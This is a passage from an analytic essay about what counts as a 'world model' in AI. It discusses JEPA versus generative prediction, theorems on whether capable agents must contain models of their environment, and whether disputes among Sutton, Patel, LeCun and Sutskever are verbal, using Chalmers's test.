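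Probes could estimate physical quantities from the representations. In Push-T, a linear probe's estimates had a correlation of 0.99 with the block's true location and 0.90 with its angle. The planning results provide evidence that probes can't, because the planner chose its actions using these representations and predictions of how they would change. In these small environments, LeWorldModel therefore has a world model by LeCun's definition, although it leaves out z and predicts only one outcome for each action.

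The researchers also measured surprise, the gap between the predicted and the actual future. When an object jumped to another place, surprise rose sharply in all three environments. When an object changed colour, the rise was smaller and not statistically significant. This is what LeCun would hope for, since colour doesn't affect how a block moves. By contrast, the video generators that Kang and colleagues tested relied more on colour than on any other property. But ignoring colour would be a serious fault in a model that drives a car, because it has to tell a red light from a green one.

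Other lost details could matter to a robot. Maes and colleagues trained a separate decoder to turn predicted representations back into pictures. The pictures showed the overall scene correctly but didn't fully preserve the angle of the robot's gripper, and a robot needs that angle to pick up a cup. LeWorldModel can also plan only a short way ahead, and it needs recordings that cover the environment well.

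### The case for predicting raw data

Xing, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critiques of World Models*, defend generative prediction. They agree with LeCun that a world model must show what different actions would lead to. For this reason they don't count video generators such as OpenAI's Sora, which produce a fixed clip. Their main objection is to how a JEPA learns. Let h be the encoder, f the predictor, and o and o′ the observations before and after an action a. A JEPA reduces the latent loss,

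L_latent = ‖f(h(o), a) − h(o′)‖.

Xing and colleagues would add a decoder g, which turns the predicted representation back into an observation, and reduce the generative loss,

L_gen = ‖g(f(h(o), a)) − o′‖.

Xing and colleagues prove that an encoder that gives every input the same representation can bring the latent loss to zero. Such an encoder is not the best solution under the generative loss, because a single output can't match two different observations. LeCun says the same about this collapse and adds other terms or methods to prevent it, so the proof about the latent loss doesn't refute him. Xing and colleagues also object that these additions are hard to tune. This objection was stronger before LeWorldModel, although the two-room result shows that a penalty against collapse can still do harm.

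They then offer a theorem that relates the two losses:

L_latent ≤ L_gen + ε,

where ε is the most a representation can change when it is decoded and encoded again. As stated, the theorem appears to need another condition. Suppose the encoder multiplies a measurement by 10 and the decoder divides by 10. Then ε is zero, but an error of 1 in the measurement becomes an error of 10 in the representation, so the latent loss is ten times the generative loss. The inequality does hold if the encoder never stretches distances.

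Even then, the theorem doesn't settle the dispute. It implies that a system that predicts observations well also predicts representations well, but not the reverse. Xing and colleagues see this gap as a weakness, since a system can have a low latent loss and still make important mistakes. LeCun wants the gap, because a system that ignores the static on a television in the background should predict representations well and pixels badly. Whether the gap is harmful depends on what the encoder left out, which the theorem doesn't cover.

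Xing and colleagues are more convincing about accumulating errors. LeCun argues that if each token has a probability e of taking an answer off course, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. This probability shrinks with length in the same way as the chance of predicting a long run of responses in a text environment. His argument assumes that the model never recovers from an error, but language models sometimes notice and correct their mistakes. Xing and colleagues point out that a JEPA also feeds its predictions back into itself. Maes and colleagues acknowledge that errors build up as a result, which is why their planner keeps checking the real scene. Accumulating errors are therefore no reason to prefer a JEPA.

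The two sides also disagree about data. LeCun estimates that a four-year-old has taken in 1.1 × 10¹⁴ bytes through the eyes, slightly more than the 0.9 × 10¹⁴ bytes of text used to train a large language model. Xing and colleagues reply that video is highly repetitive, while text describes things that a camera cannot record, such as motives and regrets. Finzi and colleagues' finding that web text had more learnable structure than small photographs also suggests that counting bytes is a poor way to compare visual data with text.

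Xing and colleagues defend tokens too. They prove that a long enough sequence of tokens can distinguish any two measurements that differ by more than a chosen amount. Three decimal digits, for example, can give a position within a metre to the nearest millimetre. The proof shows that tokens can carry the information, but not that a network will learn from them easily. The network that Liu and colleagues examined received planets' coordinates as tokens and never fully learned which positions were close together.

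*PAN* (2025), which presents the generative model that followed from this critique, argues that the decoder only has to tie the training to something observable, not reproduce every pixel. Some evidence also suggests that the two methods work well together. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) compares video generators that could reconstruct images equally well from their representations. Adding latent prediction to the training lowered FID, a measure of how far generated images differ from real ones, from 9.4 to 8.3, while training on pixel prediction instead gave 9.3. These scores measure image quality and not success at planning.

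### Language models and JEPA on one spectrum

*From Tokens to States* (Dubois, 2026), a draft opinion paper, argues that language models are already world models of a restricted kind. It defines the state as the text so far, the action as the choice of the next token, and the transition as adding that token to the text. If the state is "The cup is" and the action is "full", the next state is "The cup is full".

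This is formally correct but establishes little, because any text editor can add a word to a sentence. The learned part of Dubois's scheme is the language model's next-token probabilities, which the scheme treats as a policy for choosing actions. That is close to LeCun's description of language-model agents, and it doesn't show whether the model can predict what happens to a real cup.

Dubois has a better reply to LeCun's complaint that language models predict tokens rather than states. He says the complaint confuses the interface with the representation, and cites Othello-GPT's internal representation of the board. This answers the complaint, but not LeCun's requirement that a model predict the results of actions.

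He then places five training methods on a spectrum. The first two predict the next token and several tokens at once. The third predicts a summary of the text to come, and the fourth predicts the network's own next internal state. The last is JEPA. Dubois cites a system of the fourth type that still learns from ordinary text, so a developer can move towards predicting abstract states and still use the huge supply of text on the internet. This is good evidence that there are options between the two LeCun contrasts, predicting tokens and predicting abstract states.

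The last step on the spectrum, to JEPA, is a bigger change than the others. Dubois says that each step removes one restriction, but this one brings in observations of the world and outside actions, and he admits that it loses the advantages of both plentiful data and a well-suited architecture. He estimates that about 10⁹ examples of actions and their results are available, compared with 10¹³ tokens of text. This shortage may be less serious than it looks, since V-JEPA 2 learned mostly from ordinary video and needed robot data only for the second stage. Dubois agrees with LeCun that current language models cannot plan with an abstract, action-based model while checking the results, but he expects developers to achieve this by gradually changing those models rather than abandoning them.

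## Whether capable agents must contain a model of their environment

Sutton and LeCun want developers to give agents a transition model. Several theorems support the stronger claim that any sufficiently capable agent already contains a model of its environment, even if nobody designed it to. Unlike Sutskever's argument, which starts from success at predicting, these theorems start from success at acting.

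### The good regulator theorem

The oldest of these results comes from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, Conant and Ashby (1970) studied regulators, which act to keep some outcome steady. The system's state s and the regulator's action r together determine an outcome z. Conant and Ashby called a regulator optimal if the outcome has the lowest possible entropy, which means it is as predictable as possible.

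Suppose a controller has to keep a greenhouse at a steady temperature. On cold nights it turns on the heater, and on hot days it opens the vents. If it used the heater on only some cold nights, the temperature would vary more. In general, if a regulator sometimes takes one action and sometimes another in the same state, and these lead to different outcomes, it can lower the entropy by favouring one of them. An optimal regulator therefore takes only actions that lead to the same outcome in any given state. If there are several such actions, it can stick to one of them without doing any worse. The simplest optimal regulator's action is then a function of the state,

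r = h(s).

Conant and Ashby call such a regulator a model of the system. They conclude that the brain, to the extent that it regulates successfully and efficiently, must learn by forming models of its environment.

This is a very weak sense of "model". As Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) point out in *General agents contain world models*, the function h can give the same action for every state. If the best way to keep the air in a room still is to leave the window shut in all weathers, then a regulator that always leaves it shut counts as a model of the wind. Low entropy is also an odd measure of success, since a greenhouse that is always at 60°C has a perfectly steady temperature, but one that kills the plants.

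Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, adds that the proof assumes the regulator sees the system's state perfectly. The regulator then has nothing to work out, and one that merely copied its input would count as a model. Conant and Ashby conceded that some optimal regulators are not models even in their sense, though they dismissed these as "unnecessarily complex". The theorem inspired Li and colleagues' own definition, but they think its premises are highly unlikely to hold in real settings.

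Wentworth repaired the theorem by making the regulator remember something. Suppose a woman looks at the sky in the morning and writes herself a note, because she will have forgotten what she saw by the time she has to make a decision. If she only ever has to decide whether to carry an umbrella, and she carries one whenever the chance of rain is above 30%, she only needs to write "yes" or "no". If she might also have to decide whether to hold a party indoors, which is worth doing only if the chance is above 65%, her note has to distinguish a 60% chance from a 70% chance. With enough possible decisions, the shortest adequate note has to give the probability itself.

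His proof needs four conditions:

- The regulator makes optimal decisions.
- Some information arrives early, and the regulator has to keep it until it decides.
- It stores as little information as it can.
- Any two different beliefs about the system call for different choices in at least one of the decisions it might face.

Under these conditions, the regulator's memory must correspond exactly to its belief state, though it can encode the probabilities in any form, such as odds. The argument closely resembles the one for causal states, since both assume the best possible performance and the least possible memory. Trained networks generally meet neither condition, and transformers have less need to summarise the past in advance because they can look back at earlier inputs.

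Wentworth's version yields a state representation and leaves open whether the regulator knows what its actions would do.

### Agents that can pursue many goals

Some agents seem to work without a model. A cart with a light sensor on each side, each wired to the opposite wheel, will steer towards a lamp. *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) notes that artificial life researchers have built many systems that perform tasks with no apparent model. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model, and that all intelligent behaviour could come from agents that simply respond to what they perceive.

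The cart has only one goal, however. Richens and colleagues ask what an agent must know if it can achieve many goals in the same environment. They define a world model as an approximate transition model. They make three sets of assumptions.

The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent always sees which one it is in. The agent has at least two actions, the transition probabilities never change, and the agent can get from any state to any other.

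A goal is a sequence of steps, such as "go to the kitchen, then turn on the dishwasher". The number of steps is the goal's depth. A goal can also offer alternatives, as when a maintenance robot must either repair a machine or find an engineer and report the fault.

The agent always takes the same action given the same goal and history. For every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best that any agent could achieve. If the best possible chance is 0.8 and δ is 0.1, the agent's chance must be at least 0.72. The agent may still fail often at goals that are nearly impossible for any agent.

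Richens and colleagues prove that the choices of any such agent determine an estimate p̂ of every transition probability p, with an error of at most

|p̂ − p| ≤ √(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

The table gives this limit for a transition with a true probability of 0.7.

| Depth of goals, n | δ = 0 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 0.145 | 0.205 | 0.458 |
| 201 | 0.046 | 0.065 | 0.145 |
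| 2,001 | 0.014 | 0.020 | 0.046 |

Longer goals can make up for poor performance. For example, an agent that is only a tenth as successful as the best possible agent at goals of depth 201 has the same minimum model accuracy under this limit as a perfect agent with goals of depth 21.

The guarantee is weak for rare events. If an event has a true probability of 0.01, a perfect agent with goals of depth 201 could be wrong by about 0.01 and so treat the event as impossible. A good text predictor can miss the rule about two dangerous medicines for a similar reason.

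### How to read a probability from an agent's choices

The proof is a procedure for extracting information about the environment from an agent's behavior. Suppose a robot stands in front of a sticky door that opens on 70% of pushes. We don't know this figure and can't look inside the robot, but we can give it goals and watch what it does.

We offer it two alternatives. It can raise its left arm and then have the door open at most k times in the next ten pushes, or raise its right arm and have the door open more than k times. After each push it returns to the shut door and tries again. Nothing it does affects how often the door opens, so its only decision is which arm to raise. The goal has a depth of 21, because it consists of the raised arm, ten pushes and ten results.

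| k | Chance of at most k openings | Chance of more than k openings | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.150 | 0.850 | Right arm |
| 6 | 0.350 | 0.650 | Right arm |
| 7 | 0.617 | 0.383 | Left arm |
| 8 | 0.851 | 0.149 | Left arm |

We ask the question for each k in turn. A perfect robot switches arms at k = 7, and dividing 7 by the ten pushes gives an estimate of 0.7. (Richens and colleagues also use a version that subtracts half a step, which gives 0.65.) The estimate is rough because a perfect robot would switch at 7 for any true probability between about 0.65 and 0.74. With 100 pushes, the steps between possible estimates are ten times smaller.

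We can also estimate the probability from a less competent robot. If δ is 0.2, the robot may pick the worse alternative only when its chance is at least 80% of the better one's. The chances aren't that close in any row of the table, so the robot still has to switch at 7. If δ is 0.5, it could switch anywhere from 6 to 8, and our estimate could be 0.6, 0.7 or 0.8. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and result gives the full transition model.

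Richens and colleagues tried a simpler version of this procedure in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random behaviour, then tested them with goals of various lengths. With a depth setting of 50, the average error in the recovered probabilities fell from 0.157 for the agents with the least training to 0.034 for those with the most. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing useful about them, but the procedure still worked because the agents did well on average.

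However, these agents planned with explicit transition models, so the experiment shows that the procedure can recover a model known to be there. It doesn't test the more surprising claim that an agent built without a model would learn one anyway.

### Why immediate goals are not enough

The theorem doesn't apply to agents that care only about the result of their next action. Suppose a robot wants a door to open at once and can either push or pull. If pushing works 70% of the time and pulling 20%, it should push. It should also push if the figures are 90% and 80%, or 3% and 2%. The robot only needs to know which action is better, so an observer can't infer from its choice how well either one works.

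Richens and colleagues prove that an agent's choices may not be enough to work out the environment's probabilities if the agent must achieve all its goals immediately. In the environment they use for the proof, every action has the same effects, so any choice is optimal whatever the probabilities are, and nobody could learn them from an optimal agent's choices. The longer goals avoid this problem because the best choice depends on how often the same action succeeds and fails.

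### Random choices and hidden states

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that sometimes choose actions at random and to environments that agents can't fully see.

For random agents, the result requires δ to be below 1/2. A robot that tossed a coin to decide which arm to raise would achieve the goal half the time for every k. That is always at least half of the best possible chance, so it would count as competent at δ = 1/2 while revealing nothing about the door. Below that limit, whichever arm the robot raises more often is still informative. The error limit becomes

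|p̂ − p| ≤ √(2p(1 − p)L / m) + 2L/(3m) + 1/m,

where m is the number of tries and L is the natural logarithm of 2(1 − δ)/(1 − 2δ). For the sticky door and a perfect agent, this gives 0.32 for ten pushes, compared with 0.145 in the original theorem. For 1,000 pushes the two limits are much closer, 0.019 and 0.014.

The extension to hidden states holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, so the robot never knows whether it is at the door or whether the door has opened. Cifuentes explains that the goals in the proof have no time limit. A robot that moves at random will therefore push the door ten times eventually, and no strategy does better. The only skill it needs is to choose the correct arm at the start, and it may achieve the goal without ever finding out that it has.

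This works because the goals refer to the true states. If they referred only to what the agent observes, and every state looked the same, the best way to act wouldn't depend on the transition probabilities, and nobody could recover those probabilities from it. Cifuentes also warns that the result might fail if the agent had to act quickly. Real agents usually face time limits and judge success by what they can observe, so the extension applies to them less well than its title suggests.

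Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough. "At most 7 openings in 10 pushes" covers 968 sequences of results, and the original proof treats each of them as a separate alternative. Cifuentes needs only two alternatives at a time, such as three openings in a row or one failure. For the sticky door, three openings have a probability of 0.343 and one failure has a probability of 0.3, so a perfect robot picks the three openings. If the choice is between four openings and one failure, it picks the failure, because four openings have a probability of only 0.240. From these two choices alone, we can infer that the probability of the door opening on each push is between 0.68 and 0.72.

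### Adapting to a changed environment

All of these agents face new goals in an environment that stays the same. In 2024, Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt published an earlier result about agents whose environment changes. According to Richens and colleagues, it shows that an agent that can adapt to a large enough set of changes must have learned a causal model, which represents what causes what.

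Adapting to changes in the environment takes more knowledge than pursuing new goals does. Suppose that pressing a button turns on a lamp and a buzzer together 70% of the time and otherwise does nothing. The lamp's circuit might set off the buzzer, or the buzzer's circuit might light the lamp. The transition probabilities are the same either way, so an agent can plan perfectly for any goal involving the lamp and the buzzer without knowing which is true. But if somebody breaks the lamp's circuit by removing the bulb, the buzzer will stop working only if the lamp's circuit controls it. An agent that has to do well after such changes needs to know which device controls the other.

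A transition model contains some causal knowledge, since it gives the effects of the agent's actions, but it can leave out how the parts of the environment affect each other within a single step. Richens and colleagues leave open exactly how much causal knowledge their theorem requires.

### A model that an observer can recover and a model that the agent uses

The extraction procedure shows that an observer can work out the transition probabilities from an agent's choices. As Richens and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't show that the agent uses them to plan. A robot could have a stored list of the right first action for every possible goal. The list would contain "right arm" for k = 6 and "left arm" for k = 7, but not the figure 0.7. An observer could still work out that figure by asking the robot for its first action in both cases. Li and colleagues would deny that this robot has a world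 model, for the same reason they deny that the tic-tac-toe table has one.

In practice, such a list would be too long to store. According to Cifuentes, the number of goals grows doubly exponentially with their depth, while the transition model stays the same size. So an agent with limited memory that can handle every goal must compute its answers, and storing the transition probabilities is a way to do this that needs little memory. This is a good reason to expect something like a model inside the agent, but it depends on a memory limit that the theorem doesn't assume.

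The extraction procedure is the same for every agent and environment, so what it reveals about the door must have come from the robot, whereas a probe may compute part of the answer itself. But the procedure can miss knowledge that a probe would find. A robot might know exactly how often the door opens and still plan so badly that its choices don't reflect this.

To find out whether the robot uses an internal estimate, researchers would have to change the estimate and see how the robot behaves. If they changed it from 0.7 to 0.4, a robot that uses the estimate should switch arms at k = 4 instead of 7. The theorem alone is compatible with an agent that goes straight from a state and a goal to an action, which LeCun contrasts with planning.

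The theorem also assumes a great deal. Choosing correctly between "at most 7" and "more than 7" openings is almost the same as answering a question about the door's probability, so assuming that an agent makes such choices well already assumes much of the knowledge that the theorem is meant to show it has. Richens and colleagues can reply that we can measure competence, whereas earlier theories simply assumed that agents have models. Their proof also needs competence only at a small set of goals for each transition. But an agent can be very good at ordinary tasks without meeting this standard. The taxi networks found shortest routes almost perfectly but failed on detours, and the theorem doesn't apply to them because they had learned to pursue only one kind of goal.

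Richens and colleagues conclude that a general agent must learn a model of its environment, so the difficulty of learning that environment limits how general the agent can be. If the environment is too complex to model in advance, they expect the agent will have to keep learning as it acts, as Sutton recommends.

It is unclear whether any of this applies to language models. A base model only continues text, so it isn't the kind of agent the theorem describes. Reinforcement learning and other post-training bring a model closer by teaching it to follow instructions that can take many steps. But it usually picks its tokens partly at random, sees only part of its environment, and works in a world that keeps changing. Cifuentes's version allows for the randomness and, with the limits above, for the hidden states, but it still assumes a finite environment with fixed probabilities. Neither paper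 tests a language model. Researchers could put one in a small simulated world, give it choices like those about the sticky door, and see whether it switches at the right point. Even if it did, the ability might come from post-training rather than next-token prediction.

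## Whether the disagreement is about facts or about words

In October 2025, Patel restated Sutton's position as strongly as he could in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*. In this version, most of the computing power used for a language model goes to running it for users, and it learns nothing during that time. In training it learns from what people provide, including the exercises that developers set it in reinforcement learning. It therefore learns a model of what people say, not of how the world responds to its actions.

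Patel replied that whether this knowledge is called a "world model" or a "model of humans" "seems like a semantic debate". He cares whether it helps a system start learning from what actually happens. He compared Sutton's objection to telling someone pasteurising milk to stop heating it because people will want to drink it cold.

He uses language models to learn about subjects from biology to history, and finds them flexible and coherent. He agrees that nobody trains them specifically to model how their actions will affect the world. But if we refuse to call what they have a world model for that reason, he wrote, we are defining the term "by the process we think is necessary to build one" and ignoring the abilities it implies.

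Sutton could answer that his definition does name an ability. He told Patel that a world model "would enable you to predict what would happen", and a system either can or can't do this, however it learned. Explaining biology and history is a different ability. A historian of sailing might explain well how crews survived storms but not know what a particular boat will do if she lets go of a rope.

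Patel's complaint fits some of Sutton's other remarks better, such as his demand that a system change when something surprises it. Suppose an agent spends a year learning its way around a house, and engineers then make a copy that can't learn. On the first day, the copy predicts as well as the original. If Sutton denied that the copy had a world model, he would be defining the term by process, as Patel says. He could instead say that the copy has a world model that will go out of date. His remarks about experience would then be a factual claim about how systems get and keep good models.

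### Chalmers's test for verbal disputes

*Verbal Disputes* (2011), by the philosopher David Chalmers, offers a way to check whether a debate is about words. It begins with a story from William James, in which a man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving so that the trunk is always between them. The man goes round the squirrel if "going round" means being north of it, then east, south and west, but not if it means being in front of it, then on its right, behind it and on its left. Once people separate the two meanings, they have nothing left to argue about, since they agree about where the man and the squirrel were at every moment.

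Chalmers calls a dispute verbal if it arises wholly because the parties disagree about what a word means. It is partly verbal if they also disagree about something else that contributes to the dispute. Because people often can't define their own words, he suggests a test that doesn't depend on definitions:

1. Ban the disputed word.
2. Look for a sentence without it that the parties still disagree about, where this disagreement is part of the original one.
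3. If there is such a sentence, argue about that. If there isn't, the dispute was probably verbal.

To test whether a dispute is only about a word, we can ban the word and see whether any disagreement remains. Without the word "planet", people who argue about whether Pluto is one may find that they agree about everything else, but without "murderer", people who argue about a defendant may still disagree about whether he used the knife. When each side has its own definition, Chalmers numbers the meanings. In a debate about free will, "freedom₁" might be the ability to do what one wants and "freedom₂" the ability to be the ultimate origin of one's choices. The parties can then ask whether they disagree about either, for example about whether moral responsibility requires freedom₂.

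The result depends on who is arguing, because two people may disagree about a sentence only because they use a word differently, while two others disagree about the facts. If the new sentence contains another troublesome word, we have to repeat the test. The test can also fail if no other words can express what the banned word meant, as with "good" in a language with no other moral words. This is unlikely to happen with "world model", since everyone in the debate can explain it in other words.

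People can also seem to agree only because they use the same words. Dubois and Patel both say that language models have world models, but Dubois's formal argument relies only on the fact that a language model adds tokens to a text. Sutton could accept that fact without retracting anything he said to Patel.

### Sutton and Patel

Patel and Sutton use "world model" in different senses. Patel claims that language models have knowledge that lets them answer many kinds of questions about the world. Sutton denies that the models can predict what will follow from their own actions, and Patel grants that nobody trains them specifically to do this. Both claims can be true, so this part of the dispute is about words.

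They do disagree about whether learning from text is a useful start for learning from experience. Sutton bases his answer on his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", which argues that methods built on human knowledge eventually lose to general methods that use more computation. He told Patel that researchers could always have started with human knowledge and added the general methods later. He saw nothing wrong with this in principle, but said that in practice it "has always turned out to be bad". He speculated that people get locked into the approach they began with.

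Patel points to two programs that play the board game Go. AlphaGo learned from human games before improving further, while AlphaZero learned without them. AlphaZero was better, but both were superhuman, so starting with human games did not prevent AlphaGo from becoming superhuman. Patel adds that language models have reached gold-medal standard in mathematics through reinforcement learning, and that they couldn't have done so without first learning from human text.

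A rough calculation supports him. Suppose a problem has one correct answer, 20 tokens long, drawn from a vocabulary of 50,000. A network that chooses tokens at random finds the answer about once in 10⁹⁴ attempts, so in practice it never gets a reward and learns nothing. A network that has learned from text and gets each token right 80% of the time finds it about once in 87 attempts. Go is different because every game has a winner. A program that plays against itself at random still wins half its games, and it can learn from them. AlphaZero's success therefore doesn't show that a system could learn mathematical proof from nothing.

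Text clearly helps a system to start, at least where successes are rare. It is less clear whether text makes the system worse in the end, as Sutton expects. The Go results support him only weakly, because AlphaGo and AlphaZero also differed in design. A better experiment would put two copies of one design into the same environment, one with weights from text and one with random weights, and count the text training as part of the first copy's total training. The copy trained on text might lead for a long time and then fall behind, in which case both men would have been partly right. The answer may also vary with the task. Learning to predict Othello moves helped a network to answer questions about the board, but it did not help with random labels. No such experiment would test Sutton's claim that researchers get locked in, because that claim is about people.

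Patel also argued that imitation is really reinforcement learning with episodes one token long, since the network guesses and is rewarded for how well it predicted. But the two procedures differ whatever we call them. In next-token prediction, the text reveals the right token regardless of the network's guess, whereas in reinforcement learning the system finds out only how good its own attempt was. A pass-or-fail result carries at most one bit, even if the attempt was tens of thousands of tokens long. Crediting Sutton, Patel makes the similar point that animals learn far more from what they observe than from rewards. He thinks general AI will need to do this too, and suspects that developers could extend language models in this direction, perhaps by letting a model decide when to train itself further.

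Sutton and Patel also disagree about a matter of fact, how much people learn by copying others, and they would still disagree if they avoided the word "training". Sutton said that nothing in ordinary life resembles training data. When Patel asked, "What do you call school?", Sutton withdrew the absolute claim but called school an exception. Patel cited the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who argues that nobody could work out alone how to hunt a seal in the Arctic and prepare it safely, so each generation has to imitate its elders. Sutton accepted this, but called it "a small thing on top of" trial and error and learning to predict. He thinks that if we understood a squirrel, we would be almost all the way to understanding human intelligence. Patel thinks we need to explain what lets humans, and no other animal, go to the moon.

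### LeCun and Sutskever

In a passage quoted in Mitchell's *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, Sutskever says that a network trained on text learns a "compressed, abstract, usable representation" of the world, of people and of their hopes and motivations. LeCun accepts part of this. In the slides for his Brown lecture, *World Models*, he says that predicting the data works very well for text, and he has credited language models with a limited world model. Without using the terms "world model" and "understand", the two men can agree that predicting text gives a network a good deal of information about whatever people write about. The verbal part of their disagreement is whether to call that information a world model.

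The word "usable" leads to a real disagreement, because information can be good enough for answering questions but too poor for choosing actions. LeCun said at Brown University that today's AI systems are "completely helpless when it comes to the physical world". Mitchell also quotes an article in which LeCun and the philosopher Jacob Browning predicted that a system trained only on language would never come close to human intelligence, however long it was trained. Neither statement contains the banned words. Sutskever's argument implies that a good enough predictor of text could learn whatever left traces in the text, including a lot of physics. LeCun and Sutskever therefore disagree about whether text alone can teach a system to predict physical events well enough to act on its predictions.

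Testing current chatbots can't settle this, because many of them also learn from images and nearly all go through post-training. A fairer test would compare a network trained only on text with one trained only on video. Researchers would give both the same small set of robot recordings, such as the 62 hours that V-JEPA 2 used, and see which planned movements better. No experiment could establish "never", but researchers could check whether training on more text keeps narrowing the gap.

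Disputes about "human intelligence" can also be verbal. In his slides, LeCun defines intelligence as the ability to do new tasks with little or no training, and asks why AI can pass the bar exam but can't clear the dinner table. Two people could agree about both facts and still disagree about how close AI is to human level, because one cares more about law and the other about housework.

LeCun and Sutskever's disagreement is not about compression. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* defines a world model as a compression of the physical world's state transitions by a system with limited computing power. This definition resembles Sutskever's theory, but the data to be compressed are the kind LeCun favors, which are sensor recordings and agents' actions. The paper differs from LeCun on whether reconstructing the raw data helps in training, and says that only testing can decide this.

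### Looking inside and testing behaviour

Li and colleagues look for a world model in a network's activity, while Vafa and colleagues look for one in its answers. They can reach opposite verdicts on the same network, but the verdicts are compatible once they are restated more specifically. A network's activity can encode the state of the whole Othello board even if the network relies on something else when it learns a new task.

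The look-up table for tic-tac-toe is the clearest case of a disagreement about words. Both groups would agree on all the answers the table gives and on how it finds them, so any argument about whether it has a world model would be only about what "world model" means.

Li and colleagues examine a network's activity to learn whether its good performance might extend beyond the current tests, which they write is often the crucial question. Vafa and colleagues test this directly with detours. So it matters to both groups whether finding a state representation inside a network predicts how the network will behave in unfamiliar situations.

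Three results from earlier experiments are relevant to this question. The last column gives the share of routes or games that stayed legal when each move had a 10% chance of a detour.

| Network | What a probe could read | With detours (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Othello, random games | 98.3% of squares | 97 |
| Othello, championship games | 90.6% of squares | 5 |
| Taxi, shortest routes | The intersection, 91% of the time | 8 |

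The network with the most accurate representation coped best with detours, but three networks are too few to establish a rule, and that network had also seen positions like those a detour creates. A probe that is right nine times out of ten evidently guarantees very little. Researchers could find out how well a probe or an intervention predicts behaviour by training several hundred networks on varied data and measuring both representation and behaviour in each, which would be more informative than further argument about what to call the networks.

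### Five systems under four definitions

The next table applies each definition as literally as possible. The people who proposed each definition have given verdicts on only a few of these systems, and several entries are open to argument.

| System | Sutton | LeCun | Li | Vafa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *What the definition requires* | *Predicts what will happen if the agent acts* | *Predicts the next abstract state from the present state and an imagined action* | *A simple probe can read the state of the world from the activity* | *Answers follow the true state, even in unfamiliar cases* |
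| Look-up table for tic-tac-toe | Yes, unless it has to learn | Yes | No | Yes |
| Othello-GPT | Arguably | Arguably | Yes | Depends on the training data and the test |
| Orbit transformer | No, or only loosely | No | Perhaps | No |
| Large language model | He says no, but it has some of the ability | Limited | For some inputs | Mostly not, in tests of older models |
| V-JEPA 2 | Largely, after its second stage | Yes, after its second stage | Unclear | Unclear |

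The look-up table gives the board that follows from any move, so a program could plan with it, as Dyna does with its stored results, though the table does not predict the opponent's replies. LeCun wants predictions of abstract states, but nine squares with their marks are already abstract, since they leave out the paper and the handwriting. Vafa's tests examine only answers, and the table's answers are always right. Li and colleagues cite this example to distinguish their approach from those of Vafa and LeCun.

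If someone adds an imagined move to Othello-GPT's list of moves, a probe can read the resulting board from the network's activity. The version trained on random games therefore contains what a planner would need to know about the rules. The entries are marked "arguably" because the network outputs a prediction of the next move, and a planner would need the probe to read the board. In the last column, the version trained on random games passed the tests with detours, and the version trained on championship games failed them. A similar network did poorly when it had to learn random labels.

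The **orbit transformer** takes no actions as input. Sutton also told Patel that knowledge can concern "which events will follow other events", and by that looser standard the network knows a lot about planets. The entry in Li's column is "perhaps" because probes found the shape of the orbit in a related network, but Liu and colleagues did not test whether that network's predictions depended on the shape.

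**Large language models.** The results from forecasting and text environments make Sutton's flat denial too strong, though they depend partly on search software and further training. The entry in Li's column is "for some inputs" because Li and colleagues expect these models to have only local world models. As an example, they cite a 2021 study in which a language model processed descriptions of actions in one narrow setting and its activity contained traces of the current situation. Vafa's groups tested models that newer ones have since surpassed, so Vafa's entry may be out of date.

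Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* quotes the abstract for V-JEPA 2, which describes the first stage of training as "action-free" and the result of the second as an "action-conditioned world model". Dubois says that V-JEPA 2 treats each change between video frames as an implicit action, but this doesn't fit the abstract's account of the first stage. The result of the second stage meets LeCun's criteria and most of Sutton's, although the system doesn't predict rewards or keep learning. V-JEPA 2's success at recognising actions suggests that its activity contains information about motion. Li and colleagues require more than that, and they point out that a system its designers call a world model doesn't necessarily contain one in the sense Li and colleagues use.

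No system gets a plain yes in every column. The look-up table gets more plain yeses than the language model, though nobody would call it more capable. It does well because its world has only 5,478 positions, and none of the four definitions sets a minimum size for a world. As Zhu notes, the word "world" suggests knowledge useful across many environments. A "yes" therefore means little unless we know which world the system models.

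### How widely the term varies

These four definitions cover only part of the term's use. Li and colleagues found related ideas in cognitive science, the theory of regulators, causal modelling, reinforcement learning and research on sequence models. Zhu lists models of dynamics, video generators, learned simulators, and systems that predict observations and actions together, and adds that even a policy can be said to contain an implicit model of the world. Nearly every network in the table would meet his own definition, which includes any learned representation of an environment's structure, state or dynamics that supports understanding, prediction or decisions.

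*From Generation to Simulation* (2026) describes three technical traditions: predicting compact internal states, predicting pixels or tokens, and JEPA. It finds that they have been borrowing from one another since 2024. The term "world model" is also now used for more than models of the physical world. *Business World Model* (2026) describes a world model as something an AI agent uses to rehearse scenarios before choosing a course of action, and includes hand-written systems of symbolic logic among its predecessors.

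Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist who co-founded the company World Labs, divides world models into renderers that produce images, simulators that predict the next state, and planners that propose actions. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* objects that this sorts systems by their outputs without specifying what is inside them. Sutton would also resist calling planners world models, because they are close to what he calls a policy, which he separates from the model.

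Writers disagree most clearly about video generators. In *From language models to world models*, an article for France's data protection authority, Chatellier (2026) argues that OpenAI's Sora and Google's Veo are not world models because a viewer can't try a different action and see what changes. But *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* cites Sora as a prominent example of a world model in the predictive sense.

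Even a single researcher, LeCun, has used the term in two ways. In *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026) prove that, under certain assumptions, one kind of JEPA recovers the hidden variables of the world that produced its data, so that a linear function can read them from its representation. This use of the term is much closer to Li's than to the definition LeCun gave at Brown. The paper connects the two senses by arguing that a representation which scrambles the true variables can't support reliable planning.

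### Arguing over how a word should be used

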